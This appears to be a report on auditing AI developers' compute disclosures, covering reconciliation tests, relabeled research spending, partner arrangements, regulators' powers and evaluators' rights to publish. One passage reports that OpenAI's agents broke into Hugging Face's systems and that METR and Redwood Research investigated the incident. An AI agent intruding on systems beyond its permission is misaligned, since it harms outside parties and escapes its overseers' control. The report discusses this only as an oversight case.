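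If the difference is still too large, the auditor treats it as a possible misstatement, examines individual contracts and job records, and tells the board. If nothing resolves the matter, the auditor refuses to endorse the figure. The auditor should immediately treat some findings as signs of a possible misstatement, such as an altered document or a developer that forbids its cloud provider to reply.

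An auditor who tries enough definitions will eventually find one that makes the figures agree. To guard against this, the auditor can write down the candidate explanations, with the direction and rough size of each effect, before calculating any of the effects.

### Why an explanation needs support

Late growth explains part of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but less than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

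An explanation is also easy to produce. Suppose nine in ten honest companies and eight in ten dishonest ones could offer a plausible one. Hearing it then reduces the odds of a misstatement by only 11%. If the auditor also asks for a supporting outside document, which nine in ten honest companies but only one in ten dishonest ones can supply, receiving it reduces the odds by a further factor of nine.

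The experiment by Glover and colleagues and the American inspection findings both suggest that auditors settle for weak support, but neither measures how often they accept an explanation without testing it.

Investigators who persist can get to see more. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reports that the work took six days over three visits. It also reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

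### Misstatements that leave the totals unchanged

A developer can report its total compute correctly and still misreport what it used the chips for. If it labels research as work for customers, the chip sales, cloud invoices and meter readings still match its report, because the chips, payments and electricity are real.

Anthropic's accounts illustrate the possible scale, although nothing suggests that the company has done this. They show $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A tenth of that, $593 million, would pay for about 6 × 10^26 operations at $2 per H100e-hour and 30% of peak speed, enough for six training runs at the American threshold.

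Relabeling $593 million as serving costs would lower the margin after serving costs from 85% to 82%. A listed developer that wanted to show a regulator a small research program would therefore have to accept the lower margin or give investors a different split from the one it gave the regulator. A private company faces less of this pressure. An auditor should ask for both splits and reconcile them.

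Many jobs could also be classed as either research or product work. A developer might test a new model on real customers, or train one on their feedback, and honestly call either activity product work. The auditor needs a written definition of research before looking at the records, and then a random sample of jobs showing who started each one, what code it ran and where the output went.

Billing records can also be compared with chip capacity. Suppose the chips labeled as serving customers could have produced 100 trillion tokens at their measured speed, but customers paid for 60 trillion and free users received 10 trillion. The developer would have to account for the chip time that could have produced the other 30 trillion.

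Other misstatements are similarly invisible, and some need a partner's help.

| Misstatement | Why the developer's totals still look right | Further evidence to request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning part of one model's training to another model | The sum over all models is correct | Saved versions of the weights, and the date and input of each job |
| Rating work that AI led as led by people | Compute and headcount stay the same | Independent ratings of a random sample |
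| A partner runs the developer's research under its own name | The compute appears in the partner's total | All side agreements, the partner's job records, interviews with its staff |
| A partner bills chips as storage or support | The two companies' books agree | The partner's chip inventory, delivery notes and the building's meter |

A confirmation can't expose the last two, because the company that replies is part of the arrangement. The auditor needs records from someone with no stake in it, such as the chip maker or the electric utility. The partner's own auditor may also help.

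Cooperation of this kind is less likely than relabeling because more people have to know about it. The large cloud companies that have invested in Anthropic gain when it looks bigger. But they also compete with it, as Hindustan Times points out, and as competitors they have little reason to take legal risks to help it hide research.

### Who can demand answers

Regulators have the strongest powers, but each can examine only certain subjects. The EU's AI Office can request a model's training compute, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can question what a company tells investors. The Federal Trade Commission, which can issue binding demands for documents, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That investigation may or may not cover compute records.

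The accountants who audit a company's financial statements can't issue subpoenas, but a company normally needs their signed opinion to sell shares to the American public, so refusing to answer them can delay the sale. These audits don't cover the company's operations, however.

Invited evaluators have the most relevant expertise but the least power. They have no uniform rules to work under, and NPR calls their relationship with the companies they assess a "lopsided power dynamic." A developer that dislikes an evaluator's questions can decline to answer or not invite the evaluator back.

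Financial ties add to the pressure. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the embedded evaluation, and the two companies are already business partners. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

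### What evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of these people said Anthropic's position toward some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

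Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

The companies argue that an evaluator with the same access as an employee would learn things competitors would pay for, and could take that knowledge to the next laboratory. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Technology companies routinely forbid contractors to share confidential information, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have large upcoming share sales.

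Evaluators reply that the same information is often both a secret and evidence of risk. A company that can remove secrets can therefore also remove evidence, as happened to much of the evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

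Control over access can influence a report even when nobody censors it. METR and Redwood said OpenAI's feedback on their report about the Hugging Face break-in led them to edit its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and that they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted it.

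On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

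That attestation would be of little use to a compute auditor because the company is still vouching for itself. The right to report a refusal is more useful, since readers then know which questions remain open.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired criticized the agreements as a retreat from the employee-level access that CEO Sam Altman had pledged in September. Zvi agrees that the access falls short. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The scopes OpenAI described cover model behavior and monitoring, and none includes a test of its compute figures.

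An auditor of compute would need to publish much less than these evaluators do. The auditor could state that its independent expectation exceeded the reported total by 12%, that its threshold was 10%, and that late deliveries, confirmed by the cloud provider, accounted for 9 of the 12 points. Competitors would not learn the size of the fleet or what the company used it for.
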